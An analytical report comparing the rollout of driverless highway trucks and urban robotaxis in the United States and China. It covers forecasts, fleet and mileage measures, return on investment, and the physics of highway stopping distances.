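# Driverless Long-Haul Trucks and Urban Robotaxis: Which Comes First, and What the Order Says About Return on Investment in AI Adoption

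## What is being compared and what coming first can mean

Companies in the United States sell two main forms of driverless transport. A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers, mostly on city streets. A driverless long-haul truck moves freight between cities, mostly on highways and over hundreds of miles. Robotaxis reached large-scale paid service first, while driverless highway freight began in Texas in 2025 and is still small in late 2026. From about 2015 many engineers, journalists and analysts had expected trucks to arrive first, because highways look simpler than streets and a freight company saves a driver's pay for every hour a truck drives itself. Trucking had seemed to offer the better return on investment, so the actual order bears on the wider question of how far expected return explains which businesses adopt artificial intelligence (AI) early.

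A robotaxi passenger uses a phone app to enter a pick-up point and a destination, both inside the operator's service zone. A car arrives with nobody in the driver's seat. Because the passenger chooses the trip, the car has to handle nearly every street in the zone, as well as double-parked vans and cyclists.

A driverless truck runs the same road repeatedly. By July 2026, Aurora Innovation, the Pittsburgh company that launched the Texas service, offered ten routes on corridors such as Dallas to Houston and Fort Worth to El Paso, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). The vehicle is a tractor (the front unit, with the engine and cab) pulling a trailer, and it can weigh 80,000 pounds fully loaded. If a tire blows out, the truck pulls over and Aurora sends someone to it. Customers include carriers (firms that haul other people's freight)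 such as Hirschbach Motor Lines.

The usual plan for such trucks is hub-to-hub operation, in which the system drives the highway leg between terminals and people drive the local legs. Uber, the ride-hailing company, was an early promoter. Alden Woodrow, who led product work in Uber's self-driving division, said in CCJ's *Uber's autonomous venture eyes transfer hubs for driverless vehicles* (2018) that the aim was a system "to take the driver out of the vehicle" on freeways with controlled entrances and exits. Heavy Duty Trucking summarized the steps from a later white paper by Uber's freight business. A local driver takes a loaded trailer from the shipper to a hub close to the highway, an autonomous tractor pulls it to a second hub near the receiver, and another local driver finishes the delivery. This keeps the system off city streets, but every load needs two handovers and two local drivers.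 Aurora has started to eliminate some of those handovers. Its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists a route for the carrier Detmar that runs from Detmar's own facility in Midland, Texas, to a sand mine in Monahans.

### Driver assistance, driverless and unoccupied

The common vocabulary for automated driving comes from a standard published by the engineering society SAE International, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next.

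Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control at any moment, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, although at Level 3 a person must still take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system also performs the fallback, a maneuver to reach a safe state when something fails, such as pulling onto the shoulder. FAME's *Level 4* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, defines the level as the system doing both the driving and the fallback "without any expectation that a user will need to intervene".

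Level 4 applies only within a driving system's operating domain (in full, operational design domain), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the system is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples freeway traffic jams and a particular neighborhood in good weather. Robotaxis and driverless trucks are both at Level 4, but the level doesn't help rank them because the difficulty depends on the domain. Even a shuttle that circles a parking lot at walking pace can be at Level 4.

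A vehicle is driverless when the system does all the driving and nobody aboard has the job of taking over. It is unoccupied when it is driverless and also has no staff member inside, so a robotaxi carrying only a customer counts as unoccupied. For trucks, the distinction has mattered from the first month. Aurora launched its Dallas to Houston service with an observer, who rides in the cab but does not drive, in the back on some trips. Less than three weeks later, the observer moved to the driver's seat. Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR, which had built the trucks, asked for the change because of prototype parts in the base vehicle, and that the observer "will not operate the vehicle". Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) describes the role slightly differently, saying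 the person would be able to intervene if needed.

A truck with an idle observer at the wheel can still be at Level 4, because SAE International defines the levels by the role the design gives the person, regardless of what that person does. But an uneventful trip is weaker evidence that the truck can drive safely on its own when someone could have taken the wheel, and the carrier or the developer is still paying the observer.

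Aurora unveiled its second generation of trucks in July 2026, on tractors made by International. The trucks need no human in the cab, but a company spokeswoman told Transport Topics that a roadside assistance specialist may sometimes ride in the back on longer routes, so a driverless truck can still carry a person. The word "autonomous" is used even more loosely. A Volvo subsidiary began what it calls commercial autonomous deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2026, but it plans to start driverless operations on its factory-built trucks only in the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026).

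### The forecast that trucks would come first

The company most closely tied to the idea was Otto, a San Francisco startup that former Google employees Anthony Levandowski and Lior Ron founded with two others in early 2016. Otto made a kit that turned an existing truck into a self-driving one. When the company went public with its plans that May, Fortune (2016) put the price at $30,000 and wrote that the kit could bring "a quick return on investment" to owners of $150,000 trucks that cover hundreds of miles a day. Uber bought Otto in August for a reported $680 million. "Highways are simpler by nature," Ron said that month in Transport Topics' *Otto's Autonomous Trucks Drive Almost 24/7 to Refine Technology of Tomorrow*, citing the absence of pedestrians, crosswalks and traffic lights. He expected the system to be ready in much less than five years.

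Alain Kornhauser, who headed Princeton University's program in autonomous vehicle engineering, compared trucks with cars directly. In NPR's late-2016 story *For The Long Haul, Self-Driving Trucks May Pave The Way Before Cars*, he said the change would likely come "en masse faster in trucks than it would in cars". His reasons were much the same as Ron's: smooth roads, well-marked lanes, no bicyclists and no children playing ball. "The self-driving is easy," he said. Both had a commercial interest in truck automation, since Kornhauser had a company working on it and Ron had a kit to sell.

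The consultancy McKinsey was more patient. In McKinsey's *Distraction or disruption?*, from December 2018, its analysts expected four waves:

- within three to five years, convoys of wirelessly linked trucks with a driver in each;
- in about five to seven years, convoys with a driver in the lead truck only;
- in roughly seven to ten years, single trucks with nobody aboard throughout the interstate system, with local drivers meeting them at the exit;
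- more than ten years out, trucks that need no driver from loading to delivery.

The third wave falls between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. Aurora started in 2025, close to that timetable, but on only a handful of corridors in the Southwest, which are a small part of the interstate system.

Aurora had changed its own business because of the forecast. It began in 2016 with self-driving cars and partnerships with carmakers. By late 2019 it was focusing on trucks, and its executives later gave 2023 or 2024 as the date for them, with ride-hailing to follow a year or two afterwards, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Trucks Move Past Cars on the Road to Autonomy*, a repost of a Wired article. The company's July 2020 statement, Aurora (2020), gave three reasons for starting with freight: trucking had the largest market, the best unit economics (the revenue and cost of each truck or mile),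 and the most accommodating service requirements. Aurora did not explain the last reason, but presumably it meant that a shipper will accept a fixed route between two terminals, while a taxi passenger wants to go to a particular place immediately.

*This Year, Autonomous Trucks Will Take to the Road*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2021, still predicted that driverless trucks were about to overtake driverless cars. Its main example was TuSimple, a San Diego startup that had 40 trucks on routes that were about 95 percent highway and planned its first runs with nobody aboard for later that year. In March 2024 the editors added a note above the article saying that TuSimple was shutting down its American business, Waymo (Alphabet's self-driving company) had dropped trucks for taxis, and driverless trucks were "still no more than a definite maybe".

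Several of these forecasts, though, were for trucks that would still carry a driver. Otto's 2016 plan kept a driver aboard to handle everything off the highway, from refueling to weigh stations, and to sleep in the back in between. Kornhauser expected the trucker to stay, probably in the driver's seat. In MIT Technology Review's *Self-Driving Trucks* (2017), published that February, Otto's product manager, Eric Berdinis, said the company was "at least a decade away" from trucks with no driver in them. Five weeks later, Ron predicted that driverless trucks would be a routine sight on American freeways within the next decade, which ends in March 2027, as reported by Vanian (2017) in *In 10 Years, Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Trucking, Says Otto Exec*. Perhaps Ron meant trucks with the driver asleep in the back, since in the same talk Ron described AI as a "co-pilot" for truckers for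 the foreseeable future.

MIT Technology Review disagreed at the time, granting that the economic case might be stronger for trucks than for cars but judging the technical obstacles to be higher. Unlike Ron's and Kornhauser's forecasts, this one separates the value of the job from its difficulty. The intuition that the job is easy has nevertheless outlasted the startups. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) still says the task looks straightforward to automate, "at least on the face of it", because it is mostly driving down a highway on a known route. After ten years, Paxton sees only "signs of life" for the business.

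### Four measures of "first"

How badly the forecast failed depends on what "coming first" means. That can be measured in at least four ways, which may give different results.

One meaning of coming first is making the first paid trip without a driver. By a loose definition, trucks did this first in October 2016, when an Otto truck carried 2,000 cases of Budweiser 200 kilometers down a Colorado interstate with its only human driver in the sleeper berth. Uber's robotaxi plans for Pittsburgh that autumn still called for backup drivers. That definition is hard to accept because, according to MIT Technology Review, the driver took the truck to and from the highway by hand, a car went ahead to make sure the right lane was clear, and more cars with Otto staff and state police surrounded the truck. Otto estimated that a driver resting in the back might need up to 30 seconds to get fully oriented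 at the wheel. A company can stage a first trip long before it has a service, so the date means little without the conditions.

Scale is harder to stage, and it can mean vehicles in service, trips or miles. The unit matters because a single truck run from Dallas to Houston is about 240 miles, as far as dozens of taxi rides combined. In late 2026, robotaxis lead by a wide margin on all three measures, while driverless trucks remain a small service on a few corridors.

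A third measure is the share of the market served, which depends on how the market is defined. McKinsey counted about 3.7 million heavy-duty trucks in the United States in 2016. The 200 driverless trucks that Aurora plans to have by the end of 2026 would be about one in 18,500 by that count. Their share would be far larger if the market were defined as freight between Dallas and Houston. Similarly, a robotaxi fleet can take a good part of one city's ride-hailing but a negligible part of all car trips there. Even a small share of freight can be worth a lot. American trucking companies took in $260 billion in 2016, according to McKinsey, so one percent would have been $2.6 billion.

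Profit is the last and strictest of the four measures, because a company with patient investors can add vehicles for years while losing money on all of them.

Return on investment is what an investment brings in, minus its cost, divided by its cost. Trucking firms often use payback instead, which is how long the savings take to cover the price. Otto aimed for a payback of one or two years on a retrofit of around $30,000, which implies savings of $15,000 to $30,000 per truck per year.

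That is the return to the adopter, the business that uses the system. An adopter can try a few trucks, compare the fee with the wages and idle hours it saves, and stop if the savings are too small. The developer, which builds and sells the system, spends for years before its first sale and has to spread that cost over a very large number of miles. In the second quarter of 2026, Aurora had revenue of $2 million and a loss of $270 million, with research and development costs of $211 million, Transport Topics reported. That April, Hirschbach had signed a memorandum of understanding to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. Hirschbach may profit from those trucks even if Aurora's investors never recover their money.

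The business model also determines who pays for what. Aurora owns the new trucks for now. According to its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), it planned to begin its main driver-as-a-service business in 2027, with the carrier owning the truck and paying the developer per mile for the driving system. A robotaxi company that runs its own cars is both developer and adopter, so it has no carrier to persuade but has to pay for the cars as well as the research.

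## How many trucks and taxis run without a driver

Waymo's robotaxis were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Aurora's trucks drove about 9,000 driverless miles a week in the first half of the year, which two or three busy trucks could cover. Waymo's robotaxis drove about 400 times as many miles. Aurora aims to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of December.

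### Robotaxis

Waymo began running cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. At first an employee rode in the back. The company opened its paid service, Waymo One, in December 2018 with staff behind the wheel, and didn't offer the general public in the Phoenix area rides without an employee aboard until October 2020. A small group of invited riders had taken such trips earlier, but October 2020 is the most defensible start date for a paid robotaxi service with no employee in the car.

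Growth was slow for the next three years and then very fast. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 that August and 250,000 in April 2025. The weekly figure has since doubled, even though Waymo suspended its freeway rides in November 2026. To meet its target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026, Waymo would have to nearly double that figure again in six weeks. Its fleet was about 2,500 cars in November 2025. As of November 2026, it serves 13 or 15 metropolitan areas, depending on the source.

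Tesla's driverless cars are harder to count because some of its cars carry an employee and others don't. A Tesla fleet figure can't be compared with Waymo's unless it specifies who was in the car. Tesla's service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 the company started giving some Austin rides with no employee inside. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it launched with an employee in the driver's seat, so those rides count as driver assistance. Tesla has also expanded to Houston. A former operational manager of its testing program there, Javier Medrano, has sued over his dismissal and alleges severe understaffing, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

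Zoox, which Amazon owns, uses a vehicle with no steering wheel, so no employee can drive it in the ordinary way. Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, but the rides were free, so none of them counts as the first paid trip. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, charged for driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022. It took its cars off the road after a pedestrian was badly hurt in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024.

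More than one company has contributed to the robotaxi lead, and the strongest evidence comes from China. Baidu, the search company, started charging for fully driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. It reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025, or about 240,000 a week, close to the weekly figure Waymo had reported that spring. Two smaller Chinese developers, Pony.ai and WeRide, each had roughly 1,000 robotaxis around the end of 2025, though some of those cars still carried staff.

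### One-off truck runs, 2019 and 2021

Two trucking startups each ran a truck on a public highway with nobody aboard years before Aurora's launch. One of them, Starsky Robotics, sent a truck 9.4 miles along Florida's Turnpike in June 2019. Starsky planned for its automated system to drive on the highway and for remote operators to drive at the start and end of each trip. The company closed the following year.

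TuSimple made a longer run in December 2021, when one of its trucks drove about 80 miles from Tucson to Phoenix at night. TuSimple said that no one had intervened, either aboard or remotely. One vehicle drove ahead to look for hazards, and another followed the truck, with police behind it. Otto's beer truck had a similar convoy five years earlier, but TuSimple's cab was empty.

These two runs met a stricter condition about who was aboard than Aurora did for most of its first year of service. But neither startup turned its run into a regular service.

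### Aurora's first 440,000 miles

Aurora had planned to start driverless service by the end of 2024. That October it moved the date to April 2025, and Urmson told investors that the remaining obstacles were mainly some surface-street driving and some highway construction, as ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024) reported. On May 1, 2025, Aurora announced that it had started driverless service between Dallas and Houston. Within three weeks, it had put an observer in the driver's seat at PACCAR's request.

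The observer stayed on board for more than a year. By October 2025, Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles and added a route to El Paso, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. The total passed 250,000 in January 2026, according to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and 370,000 in April. In May, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still described operation "without a partner-requested observer" as something the next trucks would make possible. An observer was therefore on board for nearly all of the 370,000 driverless miles.

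By the end of April 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven more than 5.3 million commercial miles, with about 13 miles under a person's supervision for every driverless mile. The 12 routes Aurora reported in May included both directions between Dallas and Oklahoma City, where a person was still supervising the trucks. New routes seem to be taking less time to add. Between Dallas and Laredo, Aurora went from its first supervised runs to approval for driverless operation in six weeks.

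Paxton puts the total at 440,000 miles by June 2026. Aurora's trucks averaged about 4,300 driverless miles a week from launch to early October 2025, about 10,000 from then to January, and about 9,000 from January to June. These rates are rough because the dates are known only to the month, but weekly mileage stopped growing for half a year while Aurora prepared its new trucks.

Aurora's driverless mileage was limited by the number of trucks running without a driver, since each truck was already heavily used. The trucks it ran for the carrier Werner averaged more than 4,000 miles a week in spring 2026. Its busiest driverless truck had already covered nearly 18,000 miles in a single month in 2025, according to Aurora's *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Aurora said that its miles had come from "a leaner active fleet".

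### The target of 200 trucks

TTNews' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) reported in February that Aurora planned to launch trucks without an observer in the second quarter of 2026. Aurora launched them in July, using International tractors. Its second-quarter results announcement (Aurora, 2026) describes them as running "without a person behind the wheel", which does not rule out the roadside specialist who sometimes rides in the back.

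On July 29, Urmson told analysts that 25 trucks were operating, "a handful" of them the new Internationals, according to Transport Topics. So perhaps five trucks could run with the driver's seat empty. The rest belonged to the older fleet, in which an observer sat in that seat on driverless runs. The 25 may also include trucks that were hauling supervised loads.

In October 2025, Aurora had five trucks running and expected ten by the end of that year, according to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). It was already planning to reach hundreds by the end of 2026 with tractors from Volvo, PACCAR and International. Of these, only International's tractors remain as a source of new driverless trucks in 2026. PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said in July 2026 that the company was not yet planning to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, and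 Volvo's driverless start is set for 2027. A contractor, Roush Industries, fits International's tractors with the driving system.

Whether 200 trucks is realistic depends mostly on Roush. Urmson expected 20 to 25 Internationals by the end of September. If the older trucks stay in service, that leaves more than 150 to add in three months. Aurora said Roush would reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October, or about 250 a quarter, which would be enough. But FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) said Roush would reach that rate at the end of the year, and on that schedule the target looks very hard to meet.

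Aurora's revenue forecast also suggests that it will add many of its trucks late in 2026. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $20 million a quarter, yet it forecast only $8 million for the last quarter of 2026, which is what about 80 trucks would earn in a full quarter. Even if Aurora has 200 driverless trucks on December 31, many of them will have been in service for only a few weeks.

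Aurora appears to have enough customers for all 200 trucks, since it says it has already allocated them. Its recent delays have been short, at four months for the original launch and a few weeks for the trucks without an observer. A similar delay would put the 200th truck on the road in early 2027.

The plans for 2027 are much larger. Hirschbach is due to receive the first of its 500 trucks, and Volvo plans to build hundreds of tractors with Aurora's system. In the second half of the year, the supplier AUMOVIO is due to start making a third generation of the hardware at a Texas plant that Aurora says will eventually supply tens of thousands of trucks. In October, FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported that Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150 percent above its late-2026 level.

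### Kodiak and the other highway developers

Kodiak AI, a California company that already runs driverless trucks in oilfields, is the closest to joining Aurora on the highway. In September 2026, Kodiak AI (2026) said it was on track to launch driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. Its safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its route, was 93 percent ready by the company's own measure. Later that month, Kodiak chose the road between Dallas and Houston, where Aurora had started.

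Kodiak's trucks were then completing that trip without the "safety observer" taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak uses "safety observer" differently from Aurora. Its observers' job includes taking control, so they are safety drivers and these runs were supervised. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, spoke of being ready to "pull the driver" by the end of the year (Hays, *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*, 2026).

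At the start of December, Kodiak had no driverless trucks hauling freight on highways. *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company's driverless highway debut as near on December 1. Kodiak and Charger USA had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Laredo in October (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*), but those trucks presumably had someone aboard who could drive. On December 7, Kodiak published a voluntary safety self-assessment (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks*). This was a step toward a launch but didn't guarantee one, since federal regulators invite developers to publish such documents but don't approve them.

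Volvo is working with two developers, Aurora and the Toronto startup Waabi. WBAP's *Volvo, Waabi Launch Autonomous Freight Runs From Dallas To Houston* (2026) reports that Volvo and Waabi began hauling freight between the two cities in October 2026 for customers of the logistics company Warp. The report calls the trucks autonomous, but it seems likely that they carry a driver, since Volvo's Aurora-equipped trucks won't run driverless before 2027. The Waabi trucks shouldn't be counted as driverless without evidence that no one is in the driver's seat.

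Bot Auto, a Houston startup led by TuSimple's co-founder Xiaodi Hou, took a different approach and removed the driver early. In mid-2025 it ran a truck with nobody inside between two Houston truck yards, a validation run comparable to Starsky's and TuSimple's. The California developer Plus sells its system to truck manufacturers and has set a 2027 date for factory-built driverless trucks. Its test trucks have carried safety drivers.

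Driverless highway freight is no further along outside the United States. In China, Pony.ai has been testing convoys in which a person still drives the first truck and the trucks behind follow without drivers. This is much like the second of the four waves McKinsey described in 2018. Many more Chinese trucks use driver assistance on highways, with a driver at the wheel.

The Swedish company Einride has built electric trucks with no cab, so they run with nobody on board. These trucks have mostly worked on short routes at low speed, and most of Einride's business has been in electric trucks that people drive. The value of its recurring contracts rose from $95 million a year at the end of June 2026 to $167 million in November, according to Einride (2026). The contracts cover both kinds of truck, so the increase doesn't measure growth in driverless freight.

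### Miles per week

Miles allow a fairer comparison than trips. Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025 and more than 270 million by the end of June 2026, an average of about 3.7 million a week over those nine months. These figures include miles driven empty between passengers.

| Service and period | Driverless miles per week | Staff aboard |
|---|---|---|
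| Waymo, October 2025 to June 2026 | about 3.7 million | none |
| Aurora, launch to early October 2025 | about 4,300 | observer on nearly all trips |
| Aurora, October 2025 to January 2026 | about 10,000 | observer |
| Aurora, January to June 2026 | about 9,000 | observer |
| Aurora with 200 trucks at 4,000 miles each (target) | 800,000 | nobody at the wheel of the new trucks |

The last row shows how quickly the comparison could change. Trucks run long distances at high speed for most of the day, so 200 of them could drive more than a fifth as many miles as Waymo's whole fleet. A few hundred more in 2027 would bring truck and robotaxi mileage to the same order of magnitude, unless Waymo keeps growing at its recent pace. But no developer has yet shown that it can keep a fleet of that size running 4,000 miles per truck per week. Aurora has reported that figure for a few trucks on chosen routes.

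### The order on each measure

Robotaxis began paid driverless trips about four and a half years before trucks did, with Waymo opening in October 2020 and Aurora in spring 2025. The gap is nearly six years if we count only lasting service with nobody in the driver's seat, because Aurora's observer did not leave that seat until July 2026, and then only in the new trucks.

Robotaxis operate on a much larger scale than driverless trucks, whether measured in vehicles or trips. Waymo alone had about 100 times as many cars in November 2025 as Aurora had trucks in July 2026. The gap in trips is even larger. The trucks' 9,000 miles a week equal fewer than 40 one-way runs between Dallas and Houston, compared with half a million robotaxi rides.

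Robotaxis are far ahead of driverless trucks in market share today, but their lead would shrink as Aurora expands. The market-data firm YipitData estimated in 2025 that Waymo had roughly a quarter of ride-hailing within its San Francisco zone, although Waymo's miles are still well under a hundredth of one percent of all driving in the United States. Aurora estimated in February 2026 that trucks drive 3.6 billion miles a year on the routes it was opening. At its pace in the first half of the year, Aurora was driving about one in every 7,700 of those miles. If its 200 trucks each matched the yearly mileage Aurora reports for Werner's trucks, they would cover a little over one percent.

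Neither driverless trucks nor robotaxis have shown a profit. Aurora lost $816 million in 2025. Alphabet doesn't publish separate results for Waymo, but the group of smaller businesses that includes Waymo lost several billion dollars that year.

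## Why highways look easier to automate, and how speed and weight change that

Highways lack most of what makes city driving complicated. On an interstate, a median separates the two directions of traffic, and vehicles can enter or leave only by ramps. There are no traffic lights, crosswalks, driveways or parked cars, and hardly any pedestrians or cyclists. Curves are gentle, and signs and lane markings look much the same in every state. Otto's founders made this case in 2016, and it has stayed popular. TechNode (2019) called highways and ports relatively easy to navigate compared with congested city roads with jaywalkers. S&P Global (2025) wrote that freight, unlike urban robotaxis, benefits from "predictable, structured routes".

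Traffic engineers can measure part of the difference by counting conflict points, the places where two vehicles' paths cross, merge or split. A four-way junction of two-lane streets has 32 conflict points. At 16 of them the paths cross, so one vehicle can hit the side of another. A single-lane on-ramp has one conflict point, where it merges with the highway, and a single-lane off-ramp has one, where it splits from the highway, but no paths cross at either.

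A freight route also contains much less road than a taxi zone. TuSimple's 2019 slides described fixed routes as having a "1D structure", presumably meaning that a route is a line while a city is an area. A truck driving 4,000 miles a week between Dallas and Houston would make the trip about 17 times, passing the same ramps and bridges each time. A developer can map this road in detail and collect many recordings of every difficult spot. A robotaxi zone can contain thousands of miles of street, and the car may approach each junction from several directions.

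### A merge and a left turn

A driving system has to perceive its surroundings, predict what other road users will do, and plan its own path. These tasks differ greatly between a highway merge and a left turn across traffic.

Suppose a truck is in the right lane at 65 mph when a car comes down an on-ramp. The system has to detect the car, measure its position and speed, and predict whether it will speed up and go ahead, drop back and follow, or (rarely) stop at the end of the ramp. The truck can hold its speed, slow down a little, or move left. Both vehicles are heading the same way, so the difference in their speeds is usually small.

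Suppose a robotaxi is turning left at a city junction with no green arrow. It has to detect the state of the traffic light, oncoming cars that may be hidden behind a van also waiting to turn, people on the crosswalk it will drive over, and a cyclist beside the curb. An oncoming driver may slow for a yellow light or speed up to beat it, and a pedestrian can stop or start within a single step. If six road users each have three plausible next moves, there are 729 combinations, compared with three for the lone car on the ramp. The robotaxi also has to choose a gap in oncoming traffic and finish the turn, because stopping halfway could leave it in the path of those cars.

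Prediction is harder on the highway in one respect, because the system has to forecast further into the future. A gentle stop from 65 mph takes about ten seconds, while the same braking from 25 mph takes less than four. If the system misjudges another vehicle's speed by one meter per second, its forecast of that vehicle's position will be off by ten meters after ten seconds.

Crash data also suggest that highways remove only some of the dangers. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*, a 2009 rule from the federal road safety regulator, lists three types of crash in which shorter truck stopping distances would help: a truck hitting the back of a car, a car turning across a truck's path, and a truck going straight into a car. The agency attributed 26 percent of deaths in large-truck crashes to these types. A highway with ramps nearly eliminates cars turning across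 a truck's path, but rear-end crashes still happen there, and the main problem in those is noticing a slow or stopped vehicle early enough.

### Fewer interactions, worse failures

Chris Paxton argues the opposite in a September 2026 post, under the heading "Highways Are Hard". People find highway driving so easy that their attention drifts, but Paxton would judge an automated system by its potential for catastrophe, which is much higher on a highway because vehicles take so long to stop.

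The risk per mile is the number of difficult encounters per mile, times the chance of mishandling each one, times the harm that results. Suppose a highway has a tenth as many difficult encounters as a city street, but each mishandled one does ten times the harm. To match the city's risk per mile, the system would have to be just as reliable in each encounter, so the quieter road would offer no advantage. These numbers are illustrative, and whether highways are easier overall depends on the real ones.

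Rare hazards also take longer to test. If trucks meet some hazard, such as a mattress in the lane, once every 100,000 miles, Aurora's first 5.3 million commercial miles would have included about 53 examples. A city car that met a comparable hazard every 1,000 miles would reach 53 examples in 53,000 miles. TuSimple also asked in its slides how many cases a developer has to fix before it can call a system Level 4. Developers can stage rare events on a test track or in simulation, but only the ones they have thought of.

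Urmson made a similar point about energy in a 2024 podcast interview, reported in *Why Autonomous Trucks Are Harder Than Everyone Expected* (George, 2024). He said some companies had switched to trucking after finding self-driving cars hard, because they thought freeways were straight and little happened there, and he called those companies "ill-informed". Urmson has an interest in stressing the difficulty, since Aurora sells a way to overcome it, but the arithmetic supports his point. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 70,000-pound truck at 70 mph, Urmson's example, has about 110 times the energy of a 5,000-pound car at 25 mph. Weight accounts for a factor of 14 and speed for a factor of nearly eight.

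Paxton's evidence from robotaxis is weaker. Paxton writes that driverless cars that take passengers on the highway are still hard to find, and that Waymo reached San Francisco's airport only by back roads to the rental car center. This overlooks the freeway rides Waymo opened to the public in three metropolitan areas in November 2025. But by then Waymo had been selling driverless rides on city streets for about five years. It used cars in both places, so truck weight can't explain the delay. Speed probably explains some of it, although Waymo also had a commercial reason to start with streets, where most taxi trips happen. Waymo suspended the freeway rides in November 2026 after California barred its cars from freeways, but its street service continued.

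### Stopping distance

The distance a vehicle needs to stop has two parts. During a delay of t seconds, while the system detects a problem and the brakes build up force, the vehicle keeps moving at its original speed v and covers a distance v·t. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2a). The total is:

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

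Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples it. At 65 mph, or 29 meters per second, a vehicle travels 14.5 meters during a half-second delay before braking. A truck braking gently at 3 m/s² then needs another 140 meters, for a total of about 155. A car braking hard at 8 m/s² stops in a total of about 67 meters, including the same delay.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of weight because it has the truck braking gently and the car braking hard. Federal brake standards allow a fairer comparison. NHTSA requires most loaded tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet, an average deceleration of 4.7 m/s². The car standard in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations requires a stop from 100 km/h within 70 meters, or 5.5 m/s². For tests at lower speeds, it gives a formula of the same form as the one above, equivalent to a 0.36-second delay followed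 by braking at 6.4 m/s². These are legal minimums, and many modern cars can exceed 8 m/s² on dry pavement.

| Vehicle and braking | Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance with half a second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, hard braking | 25 mph | 8 m/s² | 13 m |
| Car, hard braking | 65 mph | 8 m/s² | 67 m |
| Car, legal minimum | 65 mph | 5.5 m/s² | 91 m |
| Loaded tractor, legal minimum | 65 mph | 4.7 m/s² | 104 m |
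| Truck, gentle braking | 65 mph | 3 m/s² | 155 m |
| Car, one hydraulic brake circuit failed, legal minimum | 65 mph | 2.3 m/s² | 197 m |
| Unloaded tractor, one brake system failure, legal minimum | 65 mph | 1.6 m/s² | 271 m |

If both vehicles brake only as well as the law requires, the truck needs just 13 meters more than the car to stop. A heavier vehicle presses its tires harder against the road, so they can supply more braking force, and the extra mass doesn't lengthen the stop as long as the brakes are large enough. Speed makes a much bigger difference, since the same car braking equally hard needs five times the distance at 65 mph as at 25 mph.

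Urmson said a vehicle at 15 mph can stop within about 15 feet, while one on the freeway needs 150 to 200 meters. These figures fit the formula fairly well. With half a second of delay, a hard stop from 15 mph takes about 20 feet, so 15 feet is slightly optimistic. With the same delay, stopping from 70 mph in 150 to 200 meters means braking at 2.7 to 3.6 m/s², which is close to the gentle truck stop in the table.

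Trucks on the road may also brake less well than the standard requires. In the agency's own tests of loaded vehicles, a heavy-duty truck with its original drum brakes averaged 280 feet to stop from 60 mph. A two-axle tractor averaged 200 feet with disc brakes on every wheel and 241 feet with its original drum brakes. When testers fitted new drum-brake components to that tractor, its average rose to 332 feet because the replacement linings produced less braking torque. A truck manufacturers' association told the agency that 45 percent of trucks in crashes where braking was the main way to avoid a collision had brakes that violated regulations. Planning for braking at 3 m/s² leaves some margin for weaker brakes, and the system can brake harder in an emergency.

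### The trailer

NHTSA acknowledges that the tractor standard does not directly measure how a whole truck performs on the road. Testers attach a trailer with no working brakes to isolate the tractor's braking. In service, the trailer has its own brakes, and their condition and the weight of the load can change with every trip.

A trailer also gives a truck more ways to lose control. If the tractor's rear wheels slip during hard braking, the trailer can push the tractor sideways until the two fold together, or jackknife. The manufacturers' association told the agency that a typical unloaded tractor's rear wheels begin to slip at a brake pressure of only about 30 pounds per square inch. It warned that a tractor tuned for the shortest straight-line stop when fully loaded might behave worse in ordinary braking. A drivers' association worried that sharper stops could shift the cargo.

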